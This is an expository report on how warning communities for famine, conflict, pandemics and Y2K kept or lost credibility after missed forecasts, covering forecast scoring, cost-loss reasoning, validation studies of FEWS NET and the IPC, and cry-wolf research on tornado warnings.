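# How catastrophe-warning communities kept or lost credibility after missed forecasts

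## What warning communities do and how a forecast can fail

A warning community is a group of professionals who try to warn others of a particular disaster early enough for someone to act. Meteorologists who issue tornado warnings are a familiar example. Other communities warn of rarer harms, such as famine, war, pandemics or the failure of a technology on which nearly everyone depends. A warning is a statement that a specified harm may happen, made so that someone will act, whereas a forecast need not be meant to prompt action. The difference matters because a warning that works changes the outcome, and people who judge the warning afterwards can't see what would have happened without it.

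Experts in famine, conflict, pandemics and the Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) have all issued warnings that looked wrong afterwards, and have all faced disasters for which the warning came late or did no good. This report examines whether people then stopped listening, funding was lost or institutions closed, and how the errors led to those losses. The answers have some practical use for AI safety researchers, who warn of catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems and now have a forecasting record of their own.

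### The four communities

Two organisations do most of the world's famine warning. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) founded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985 in response to famines in East and West Africa. The US government funds it and contractors run it. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) began in Somalia in 2004. Its name refers to both a scale of hunger and the partnership that applies the scale. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. FEWS NET's own analysts decide what goes into its reports, and they forecast eight months ahead. The IPC's sixteen partner organisations work by consensus and forecast up to six months ahead, with funding from UN bodies and charities. Both write for governments and relief agencies, which need that time to buy and move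 food.

Conflict early warning took much of its present form after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. That January, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, had cabled New York that an informant had orders to register the Tutsi of Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Because the UN had received a warning, reformers afterwards wanted a shorter path from information to decision as well as better information. Today the groups that issue warnings include the International Crisis Group, a research organisation founded in 1995, as well as UN offices, regional bodies in Africa and university forecasting teams. They warn foreign ministries, the Security Council and mediators, and governments and foundations fund their work. An analyst's alert may cover the next few weeks, while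 some statistical models forecast three years ahead.

Pandemic preparedness grew out of work on influenza, which caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a global network of influenza laboratories since 1952. WHO and national agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warn health ministries, legislatures, vaccine makers and the public, and taxpayers fund nearly all of this work. Experts choose the strains for the seasonal vaccine some months before each winter. They can also say that another pandemic will come, but not when, which makes that warning hard to refute and hard to budget for.

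With Y2K, everyone knew the date. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, traced the fault to the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. In the committee's example, a faulty program counting the years from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 could return 93 or minus 7 instead of 7. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, to little effect, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. In 1993 the Canadian engineer Peter de Jager published another warning, "Doomsday 2000". Programmers, consultants and eventually governments took up the warning. They addressed anyone who owned a computer system, and the owners mostly paid for their own repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) coordinated international efforts under UN auspices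 with World Bank money.

### Four outcomes and a fifth

Forecasters usually score warnings by whether anyone issued a warning and whether the event then happened. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) explains that the US National Weather Service scores tornado warnings this way. The two answers give four possible outcomes, one of which covers two quite different situations.

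| | Harm occurs | Harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm, *or* averted disaster |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

A hit is a warning followed by the harm it predicted, even if the warning helped no one. For example, FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings before the Somali famine of 2011, but decision-makers did not act on them, according to an earlier evaluation that Seyffer and colleagues summarise.

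A miss is a harm that occurred without a warning, or with one too late to use. Spitzer (2025) reported in *The U.S. shut down its famine warning system. What's the impact?* that experts believed FEWS NET largely missed the signs of famine in South Sudan in 2020.

Correct silence, which the Weather Service calls "all clear", is sometimes due to luck. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie uses "near miss" for an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm but did not.

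A false alarm is a warning after which the harm did not occur, for a reason other than the response to the warning. In an averted disaster, the harm would have occurred if people had not acted on the warning. Ethiopia in 2016 is a good candidate for the second. In Michigan Public's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025), Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, says that FEWS NET helped to raise the alarm about a huge drought, that Ethiopians and Americans began moving food into place six months before the worst of it, and that nobody died. The claim that nobody died is a strong one for a drought of that scale, but if it is roughly right, someone who checked only whether famine followed the warning would mistake Ethiopia for a false alarm. This mistake underlies the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the threat look as if it had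 never been serious.

The two standard measures have the same problem. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, and the detection rate is the share of events that a warning preceded. For example, a famine service might issue ten warnings in twenty years. Famine follows four of them, and one more famine occurs without a warning.

- False-alarm ratio: 6 / (4 + 6) = 60%
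- Detection rate: 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

Suppose relief shipments prevented a famine in three of the six quiet cases. Then only three of the ten warnings, or 30%, were really false alarms. Eight famines happened or would have happened without the shipments, and the service warned of seven of them, or 88%. Prevention made the service look worse on both measures. If aid prevented every famine the service warned of, its recorded false-alarm ratio would be 100% and its recorded detection rate would be zero, because the only famines on record would be the ones it missed.

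Even without prevention, a high false-alarm ratio does not necessarily mean poor forecasting. Trainor and colleagues report that 74% of American tornado warnings in the five years before their study were false alarms. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence will issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes, and most people would rather take shelter unnecessarily now and then than be hit by a tornado without warning.

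### What counts as a famine

The table also depends on people being able to agree on whether the harm occurred. For famine, the IPC's five-phase scale provides an unusually exact definition. The descriptions and main cut-offs below come from the IPC's technical manual. The malnutrition column gives the share of young children who weigh far too little for their height.

| Phase | Condition of households | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
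|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Can meet food and other basic needs | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Eat just enough, cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Go short of food, or use up essential assets to avoid it | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
| 4 Emergency | Face large food gaps, or sell off their means of living | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 |
| 5 Catastrophe / Famine | Have almost no food and no way left to cope | 30% or more | 2 or more |

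An area takes the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed, as FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* explains. An area in Phase 3 can therefore contain starving families, so long as they make up less than a fifth of the population. Phase 5 has two names for this reason: a household is in Catastrophe, and only an area can be in Famine. For that, the area must cross three thresholds together:

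- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people the death threshold means twenty deaths a day, or about 600 a month.

War often stops surveyors from weighing and measuring children. They can measure upper-arm circumference instead, and the malnutrition threshold on that measure is 15%. The IPC classifies a famine "with solid evidence" when there is clear evidence on all three thresholds, and "with reasonable evidence" when there is clear evidence on two and analysts judge that the area has probably crossed the third. FEWS NET's *Famine is now occurring in northern Gaza* (2025) applies both rules. In Gaza Governorate, 36% of telephone survey respondents reported catastrophic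 hunger, and arm measurements put acute malnutrition between 12.7% and 19.9%. Nobody had good mortality figures, so the analysts inferred the death rate from the other evidence.

Three kinds of statement about famine are easy to confuse. A famine declaration means that an area has already crossed the famine thresholds. Strictly, the IPC only classifies famines, and governments or agencies declare them. A famine projection means that an area will probably cross the thresholds in a stated future period. According to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), the Famine Review Committee, led by four to six independent experts, must examine the evidence before either is issued, which typically takes two to three weeks. The weakest statement, "risk of famine", describes a realistic worst case that analysts do not expect. Declarations get the most news coverage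 but are the least useful as warnings because by then, as the IPC (2024) acknowledges, many people will have died.

A recent case from Somalia does not fit the outcome table well. The IPC had found a risk of famine among displaced people around the town of Baidoa if severe El Niño flooding struck. IPC's *Somalia* (2026) reports that it withdrew the finding in November 2026 because the flooding had not come. The area stayed in Phase 4. By the definition above this was a false alarm, since the weather and not the relief effort made the difference. But the IPC never said that famine was likely. Mackie argues that a quiet outcome does not refute a properly constructed warning, any more than a house that does not burn refutes the case for fire insurance. That seems right for a single warning. Over a long run of warnings, though, some of the disasters should happen, and nobody can check a service's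 record against its expectations unless it says roughly how many it expects.

### Four things called credibility

People say that a warner has "lost credibility" when they may mean any of four things, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

Belief is whether people think the warner is right, and surveys can measure it crudely. In a poll printed with TIME's *The History and the Hype*, 59% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about Y2K. That figure reflects belief in the threat, which is not quite the same as trust in whoever announced it.

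Compliance is whether people take the recommended action after a warning. The evidence for it is behavior, such as families taking shelter, ships being loaded with grain, and programmers rewriting code. What people do can differ from what they report. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought they had had. The ratio did predict whether residents took protective action, an effect that a survey of perceptions alone would have missed.

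Money can be tracked through budgets and unpaid invoices. Survival means that the organisation or its mandate continues to exist. A warning community can lose both while people still believe it. In January 2025 the Trump administration halted most foreign aid, regardless of programme quality, and FEWS NET went offline for the first time in its history. When Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?* appeared, FEWS NET's main contractor was still waiting for at least $100 million and had laid off more than 60% of its US staff. The service returned in stages that year under the State Department. In August 2026 aid workers noticed that its reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen had stopped, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, suspected that the government did not want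 its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities and cost, and promised to resume reporting in September. The aid workers and experts NPR interviewed still rated FEWS NET's data as the best available.

An institution's closure also does not prove that it was discredited. The Senate had authorised its Y2K committee only through 29 February 2000, and Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported that the chairman, Robert Bennett, closed it that day and pronounced the bug dead. The committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). Many people doubted that a crisis had been averted, but those doubts were not why the committee closed.

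### What four cases can support

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially when they differ in almost every way, including who funds the warners, how often their forecasts are tested, and whether the harm is expected on a known date. Y2K came once, while FEWS NET has published outlooks several times a year for decades. If one community kept its funding after an error and another lost it, several explanations will fit. The communities that are easy to study are also mostly the ones that lasted, because warners who lost every kind of credibility early on left few records and few successors to defend them. The cases can still show that a given step from error to lost credibility has happened somewhere, or has failed to happen where people expected it, and under what circumstances.

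Past cases are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail, because the disasters are too rare. This is true even of famine, the disaster counted most carefully. The IPC listed four confirmed famines in the fifteen years to October 2024, so a single miss would lower a perfect detection rate to 75%.

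## How to tell whether a warning was wrong

Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts, because one quiet season does not refute a warning. Whether people should have acted on those forecasts is a separate question, because acting on a warning can be sensible even when the disaster probably won't happen.

### When an unlikely disaster is worth acting on

Suppose a relief agency can move food into a district at a cost of C, and the food would prevent a loss of L if a famine is on its way. If p is the probability of famine, an agency that does nothing loses p × L on average. An agency that acts pays C whether or not a famine was coming. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

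p > C / L

Under what forecasters call the cost-loss rule, an agency should act when the probability of a disaster exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If moving food costs $5 million and a famine would do $100 million of damage, the agency should act on any probability above 5%. A well-calibrated warner who issues warnings right at that threshold will, on average, see no famine after 19 out of 20 of them, even if nobody sends food. The agency still breaks even with this false-alarm ratio of 95%, since it spends $100 million sending food to twenty districts and prevents one loss of $100 million. If the chance of famine averages 10% across the twenty districts, the same money prevents two famines, and 90% of the warnings are still false alarms.

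Real decisions are more complicated. If relief prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. L has to include a monetary value for deaths, and people disagree about that value by far more than a factor of two. C has to include the good the money would have done in another emergency. On the other hand, food and cash do some good in a poor district even if the rains come. Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell (2024), in *Five levels of famine prevention*, describe a policy of "no regrets" aid that relies partly on this. If $3 million of the $5 million buys benefits that last whether or not famine comes, the agency is risking only $2 million, and its threshold falls to 2%. The aid workers they interviewed nevertheless complained that donors hesitate to spend scarce money early on a crisis that may never happen.

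An agency needs a probability to apply the rule, and famine services rarely give one. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) grades the likelihood of a famine scenario from very low to very high without giving numbers. Analysts announce a risk of famine when the likelihood is moderate, and say nothing when it is low. They don't want a permanent famine warning over the Horn of Africa just because severe drought is always possible there, which seems reasonable. But a donor with a threshold of 5% would want to hear about a 15% risk, and can't tell whether "low" means 2% or 15%.

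### What quiet years prove

Imagine a warner who puts the chance of some disaster at 10% a year and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the probability of ten quiet years is:

- 0.9^10, or about 35%, if the warner is right
- 0.99^10, or about 90%, if the sceptic is right

The quiet decade was therefore about 2.6 times as likely on the sceptic's view, so by Bayes' rule an observer should shift the odds towards the sceptic by that factor. Someone who started at 50:50 should now give the warner a 28% chance of being right, and someone who started at 80% should still give the warner 61%. Ten quiet years are far from a refutation, though many people would treat them as one. At this rate, shifting the odds by a factor of 20 would take 32 quiet years.

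A disaster is stronger evidence than a quiet year. If nine years had passed quietly and the disaster had struck in the tenth, the evidence from the whole decade would have favoured the warner by a factor of about 4.

The evidence is much stronger against a warner who gave a 90% chance of disaster each year. A quiet year had a 10% probability by that estimate and a 99% probability by the sceptic's, so one quiet year shifts the odds almost tenfold toward the sceptic, and two shift them by a factor of about 98. Even for a warner who gave 90% for the whole decade, or about 21% a year, ten quiet years shift the odds by a factor of nine. The evidence against these warners therefore differs enormously, though the public may remember them all as having predicted a disaster that never came.

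These calculations assume that nobody took precautions. Suppose precautions removed 70% of the danger. The yearly risk would be 3% if the warner was right about the original danger and 0.3% if the sceptic was. Ten quiet years would then favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.3.

Forecasters can learn faster by making more forecasts. Someone who gives each of twenty districts a 10% chance of disaster every year for ten years should expect about twenty disasters, and if there are none, the forecasts are badly wrong. But one drought can hit many districts at once, so these two hundred forecasts may contain only a few dozen independent tests.

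### Famine forecasts against later assessments

Famines are too rare for this method, but FEWS NET and the IPC also project the milder phases of hunger, area by area, several times a year. Researchers have tested those projections by comparing the phase analysts projected for an area with the phase analysts later assigned to it.

Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, assessed the accuracy of FEWS NET's early warnings in Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017. They found high accuracy overall, but a significant drop during the 2015–16 El Niño and mixed results where an area was sliding into crisis. Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva (2020), in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions*, extended the work to six countries in the Greater Horn of Africa. The lead author's dissertation, *Food Security Tipping Points* (Krishnamurthy Reddiar,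 2020), contains a version of that study, which left out areas that were food-secure throughout because they would have shown little about forecasting hunger.

*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) covered a much larger area and divided the map into half-degree squares. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) went back to the smaller districts and livelihood zones that FEWS NET uses. Seyffer and colleagues also scored the IPC, but only for Somalia.

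| Study | Places and years | Projections that matched | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy Reddiar | Six countries in the Horn, 2011–19 | 80% in South Sudan to 95% in Uganda | 63% of errors too mild |
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–20 | 84% | Mostly too severe |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | 78% | Nearly all within one phase |
| Seyffer and colleagues, FEWS NET | Somalia, 2017–25 | 61.8% | 26.6% of projections too severe, 11.6% too mild |
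| Seyffer and colleagues, IPC | Somalia, 2017–25 | 64.5% | 22.0% of projections too severe, 13.6% too mild |

The IPC's slightly higher score in Somalia doesn't show that it forecasts better, because its projections covered periods roughly one to six months ahead, while the FEWS NET projections in the comparison mostly covered periods four to eight months ahead, which are harder to forecast. Both services scored low partly because of conditions in Somalia. Bertetti and colleagues found that FEWS NET was right 57% of the time there and about 92% of the time in Uganda, where most areas are food-secure and stay that way.

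Accuracy also falls as hunger gets worse. In Somalia, both services were right less than half the time about Phases 3 and 4, and a projection of Phase 4 was more often followed by a milder phase than by Phase 4. Howe and colleagues cite Backer and Billing's figure of only 29% accuracy for famine forecasts, and suggest that some of those forecasts may have prompted aid that prevented famine.

The studies may disagree about the direction of FEWS NET's errors partly because they treated aid differently. If analysts project Phase 3, but aid arrives and the area ends up in Phase 2, a plain comparison counts the projection as too severe. FEWS NET marks areas that would have been worse off without aid and estimates by how many phases. Krishnamurthy Reddiar added those phases back, so the same projection counts as correct. This is a sensible way to keep averted disasters from counting as false alarms,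 but it can overcorrect because FEWS NET's scenarios already take planned aid into account. If analysts correctly project Phase 2 with aid, adding the aid back makes their projection look too mild.

Seyffer and colleagues doubt that aid explains much of the overestimation in Somalia, because few schemes there released money in response to forecasts in those years. But ordinary relief can also lower an area's phase, and there was much more of it. Seyffer and colleagues also found that the largest errors came towards the end of major droughts or just after them, when analysts expected hunger to last longer than it did, which looks like a straightforward forecasting mistake.

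They describe the general tendency towards severity as precautionary. Two of them and a Red Cross colleague argue in Anticipation Hub's summary for practitioners, *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, that overestimating may be better than systematically underestimating. The cost-loss rule supports acting on a small chance of disaster, but it doesn't justify describing that chance as the likely outcome. If analysts raise the projected phase out of caution, they in effect choose a threshold for every donor, and donors with different costs can't undo that choice because they never see the probability.

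All of these studies test projections against later assessments that are not an independent measure of hunger. FEWS NET's analysts assess the same areas they forecast, often from similar data, so they can make the same error of judgement in both, and the projection then counts as a success. If analysts under-classify current hunger, as some evidence on the IPC suggests, sound projections will look too severe.

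### Why change is the hard part

FEWS NET's 78% accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of forecasts that require no skill. Bertetti and colleagues tested three simple rules. Repeating each area's last assessed phase was right 76% of the time, only two percentage points below FEWS NET. Taking the worse of the last two phases was right 74% of the time, and copying the phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67% of the time.

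It would be a mistake to conclude that FEWS NET adds only two points of value. Take 100 areas, of which 76 stay in the same phase and 24 change. Repeating the last phase gets 76 right and misses every change, including every new crisis. A forecaster who correctly predicts ten of the changes but wrongly predicts changes in eight of the stable areas scores 78. The two have nearly the same accuracy, but only one of them has given anybody a warning. (The split of ten and eight is invented. Many other splits would give the same score, and some would be much less useful.)

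It therefore makes more sense to look at the cases where conditions got worse. Krishnamurthy Reddiar counted 3,014 occasions on which an area deteriorated to Phase 3 or beyond, and FEWS NET had projected 1,949 of them, or 65%. A forecast that repeated the last phase would have caught none. A full judgement would also need to count the deteriorations that FEWS NET projected but that never happened. FEWS NET did best in places where crises were frequent. It missed fewer than 20% of the deteriorations in northern South Sudan, which had the most, while parts of northern Somalia had a single deterioration and FEWS NET missed it. Analysts may learn what sets off a crisis in places where they have seen several, which would make their warnings least dependable where crises are rare.

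The choice of test cases can hide whether a warning system is able to predict change. *CERES* (2026) describes a statistical system for famine warning and tests it on four severe crises, including Somalia in July 2011 and Tigray in March 2022. All four regions were already in Phase 3 or 4, so there was very little change left to predict. On the Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities for which lower is better, a forecast based only on each region's current phase scored 0.049, while one that used the long-run rate of crisis for every region scored 0.228. The system beat the current-phase forecast, but *CERES* presents the test only as a check that the system isn't broken.

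### Conflict forecasts

The problem is even worse for conflict forecasters because wars and coups start so seldom. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built one of the best-known models. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues reported in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) that it could identify countries heading for instability two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. They defined instability as civil war, genocide or political mass killing, state collapse, or a sharp turn away from democracy. The model used only four variables, of which regime type mattered most.

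The researchers had about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1955 to 2003, and instability began in 1.9% of them. Someone who predicted stability for every country in every year would have been right 98% of the time and would never have warned anyone. To avoid this problem, the researchers borrowed a method from the study of rare diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three stable cases from the same region and year, and repeated this with new sets of stable cases. They then set the model's cut-off so that it got the same percentage of onsets and stable cases wrong. An accuracy of 80% on this test means classifying about 80% of onsets and about 80% of stable cases correctly.

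In practice a forecaster has to watch every country, and most of them are stable. Out of 1,000 typical country-years, about 19 would lead to an onset:

- The model would flag 15 of the 19 onsets.
- It would also flag 196 of the 981 stable cases.
- Of its 211 alarms, 93% would be false.

These figures are rough. The stable cases had to stay stable for several years before and after the year in question, which excluded borderline countries that a real-time forecaster would have to judge. But matching by region made the test harder, because it removed easy comparisons such as Norway with Chad.

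USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, told policymakers that certain models had a demonstrated accuracy of over 80% in identifying political crises early. Few people who hear that figure will realize that only 7% of such a model's alarms may come true. A minister who expected four alarms in five to come true would soon feel misled, even if the model was working exactly as its designers said. An alarm that comes true 7% of the time may still be well worth a diplomat's attention, because a visit takes little effort compared with the harm a civil war does.

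The Arab uprisings of 2011 broke out in autocracies, whereas the model put the greatest risk in partial democracies split into hostile factions. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the model and found that it had performed relatively poorly in recent years, and not only because of the uprisings. Its predictive power had varied greatly over time and had peaked in 1995–2004, the period the original researchers used to validate it. The causes of instability seem to have shifted, in which case a model's accuracy in one decade is weak evidence of its accuracy in the next.

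VIEWS, a forecasting project based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has asked researchers to forecast events that have not happened yet. For its first competition, teams predicted how deaths from armed conflict in Africa would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021. They made forecasts for whole countries and for small squares of the map. Combining the entries gave better forecasts than the average entry. But on one of the competition's main scoring measures, a forecast of no change anywhere beat every team.

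The statistician Johannes Bracher and colleagues later showed that the measure was part of the problem. It scored forecasts on the direction of change as well as the size, and teams could often score better by predicting less change than they expected. A forecast of no change misses every new war, including the one that began in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020, a month into the competition. For its next competition, VIEWS asked teams for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, so that they could express a small chance of a very bloody month without having to predict one.

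## What repeated false alarms do to public response

A warner who follows the cost-loss rule will issue many false alarms, because even a small chance of disaster can be worth acting on. But the rule assumes that people will respond to the next warning as readily as to the last. If false alarms make people less willing to act (the cry-wolf effect), a warner should wait for stronger evidence and accept more misses. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, notes that researchers still dispute whether the effect exists, even though weather services' thresholds only make sense if it does.

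Tornado warnings are a good case for studying how repeated false alarms affect public response, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, the same households receive them year after year, and officials count the dead and injured after each tornado.

### Electric shocks and tornado deaths

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz brought the false-alarm effect into modern research with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his laboratory, he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. The science magazine Nautilus reports that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. This finding is about belief and doesn't show whether people who have come to doubt a siren will ignore it the next time it sounds.

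In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression on US casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes did more harm in places with higher false-alarm ratios, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on how they defined the area and the period.

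Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found the same pattern in tornadoes from 1998 to 2017. They accounted for the tornado's energy, the number of people in its path, the share of residents in mobile homes, and whether there was a warning. They estimated that a place with a false-alarm ratio of 80% has about 12% more casualties than a similar place with a ratio of 60%, and that a warning cuts casualties by 55%. False alarms may make warnings less useful, but if we take their model to its extremes, a warned tornado in a place where every earlier warning was false still causes about a fifth fewer casualties than an unwarned tornado in a place that has never had a false alarm.

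Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regressions leave out. Cho and Kurdzo found more false alarms where radar resolution is coarser, which mostly means far from a radar station, and people there may also live further from a hospital. Their model also assumes that a history of false alarms raises casualties by the same percentage whether or not a tornado had a warning. People can only ignore a warning if there was one, so the cry-wolf explanation predicts a larger effect for warned tornadoes, which can't be tested with this model.

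### What residents know about false alarms

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys on tornado warnings in the southeastern United States, with 4,162 respondents in all, and compared the answers with county records. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the real one. Strangely, people were more likely to take shelter if they thought false alarms were common, and also if they thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps those who worry most about tornadoes give high answers to both questions.

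In the study by Trainor and colleagues, the actual false alarm ratio did predict behaviour, although residents there were no better at estimating it. The researchers also found that people mean very different things by "false alarm". The difference in size between a warned area and a tornado's path helps explain this. Cho and Kurdzo count a warning as correct if any part of a tornado's path falls inside the warned area while the warning is in force. Since October 2007 the average warned area has been 967 square kilometres, while a tornado in the third-strongest of six categories has an average path of about 6 square kilometres, so such a tornado misses more than 99% of the warned area even when the warning is correct. Someone who counts only tornadoes on her own street will think nearly every warning false, while her neighbour may count a tornado two towns away as a hit.

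It is still odd that a ratio people can't estimate would affect their behaviour. They may have formed habits from past warnings without knowing what percentage were false alarms, or they may copy their neighbours. The ratio could also be correlated with something else about the county that affects how people respond.

### The road-salting experiments

In an experiment, the researcher sets the false-alarm ratio, so its apparent effect can't come from some other factor that varies with it. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights, and the roads froze on 18 of them. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computerised aid advised every student except those in a control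 group. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salt, and analysed the choices of 354 students, including the control group.

| Aid recommends salt from | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
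| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the aid no more often than students who never saw its advice. As false alarms fell, trust rose by less than half a point on a six-point scale, while compliance rose and then fell sharply. The students who saw the fewest false alarms trusted the aid most but ignored its advice, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

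This experiment tested only false-alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, so it doesn't show how people respond to a warner who is nearly always right, or to one whose ratio is 90% or more, which the cost-loss rule can justify for a rare disaster.

About half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. When the aid used the correct threshold of 20%, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be due to chance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without giving probabilities did not significantly change compliance, expected cost or trust. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the study, therefore favours adding a probability over reducing false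 alarms. One likely reason is that a mild night is unsurprising after a forecast of a 30% chance of frost but makes advice to salt the roads look like a mistake.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the same idea with a simpler game. Over 100 rounds, students could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations. Recommendations worked well when the best choice was the one students would have made anyway, but probabilities were better at getting students to choose differently, which is usually the purpose of a warning. Giving both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendation was worked out was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

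Probabilities can backfire when they are low. LeClerc ran another version of the game with 286 students, in which one night brought a small chance of extreme cold. Special salt for that night cost $2,000 and avoided a possible $12,000 penalty, so it was worth buying at any probability above about 17%. When the probability was 24%:

- 18% of students who saw the probability bought the special salt;
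- 74% of those who saw only a forecast low of 3°F bought it;
- 91% bought it when told that the odds of extreme cold were 9.5 times those of a typical winter night.

Students seem to have read 24% simply as "probably not." The comparison with a typical night also had drawbacks. When the chance was 10% and the special salt was a waste of money, 41% of the students who saw the comparison still bought it. On ordinary nights, this group also made worse decisions than the students who saw probabilities, and they trusted the forecasts less.

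### Forecasters who exaggerate

The aid in the road-salting game recommended action too readily or too reluctantly, but the probabilities shown with it were accurate. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, studied a worse fault, in which the probabilities themselves were wrong. They gave 2,000 people in the United Kingdom 500 points in each of ten seasons and asked how much they would spend on protection against extreme weather that would wipe out the points. Every forecast gave a probability, and those of 60% or more came with a warning. One group received accurate forecasts. A second group's forecasts often overstated the danger, sometimes reporting a 15% risk as 60%, and a third group's often understated it. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, without being told it was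 accurate.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Too many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Too many misses | 349 | 202 |

People who had seen the exaggerated forecasts offered about 8% less after a warning, a small effect by the usual statistical standard. They were forgiving, given that only about 42% of their earlier warnings had come true. A player who had worked this out and cared only about average winnings would have offered about 210 points, though nine seasons gave players little time to work it out. The probability in the final forecast affected offers more than the forecaster's record did. But false alarms in the first few seasons still reduced the final offer about as much as recent ones.

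Misses made people more cautious, whether or not they then received a warning, although the researchers had expected misses to weaken the response to warnings. Participants seem to have concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. They also paid less attention to the exact probability once a warning came, so they were liable to overspend on less likely threats.

### The price of fewer false alarms

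The US National Weather Service seems to have changed its practice because of concern about the cry-wolf effect. In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely warnings, and reviews afterwards called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, infer from the records that in 2012 forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from about two-thirds to about half, and the average notice for those tornadoes fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. Forecasters had become no better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, so they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes.

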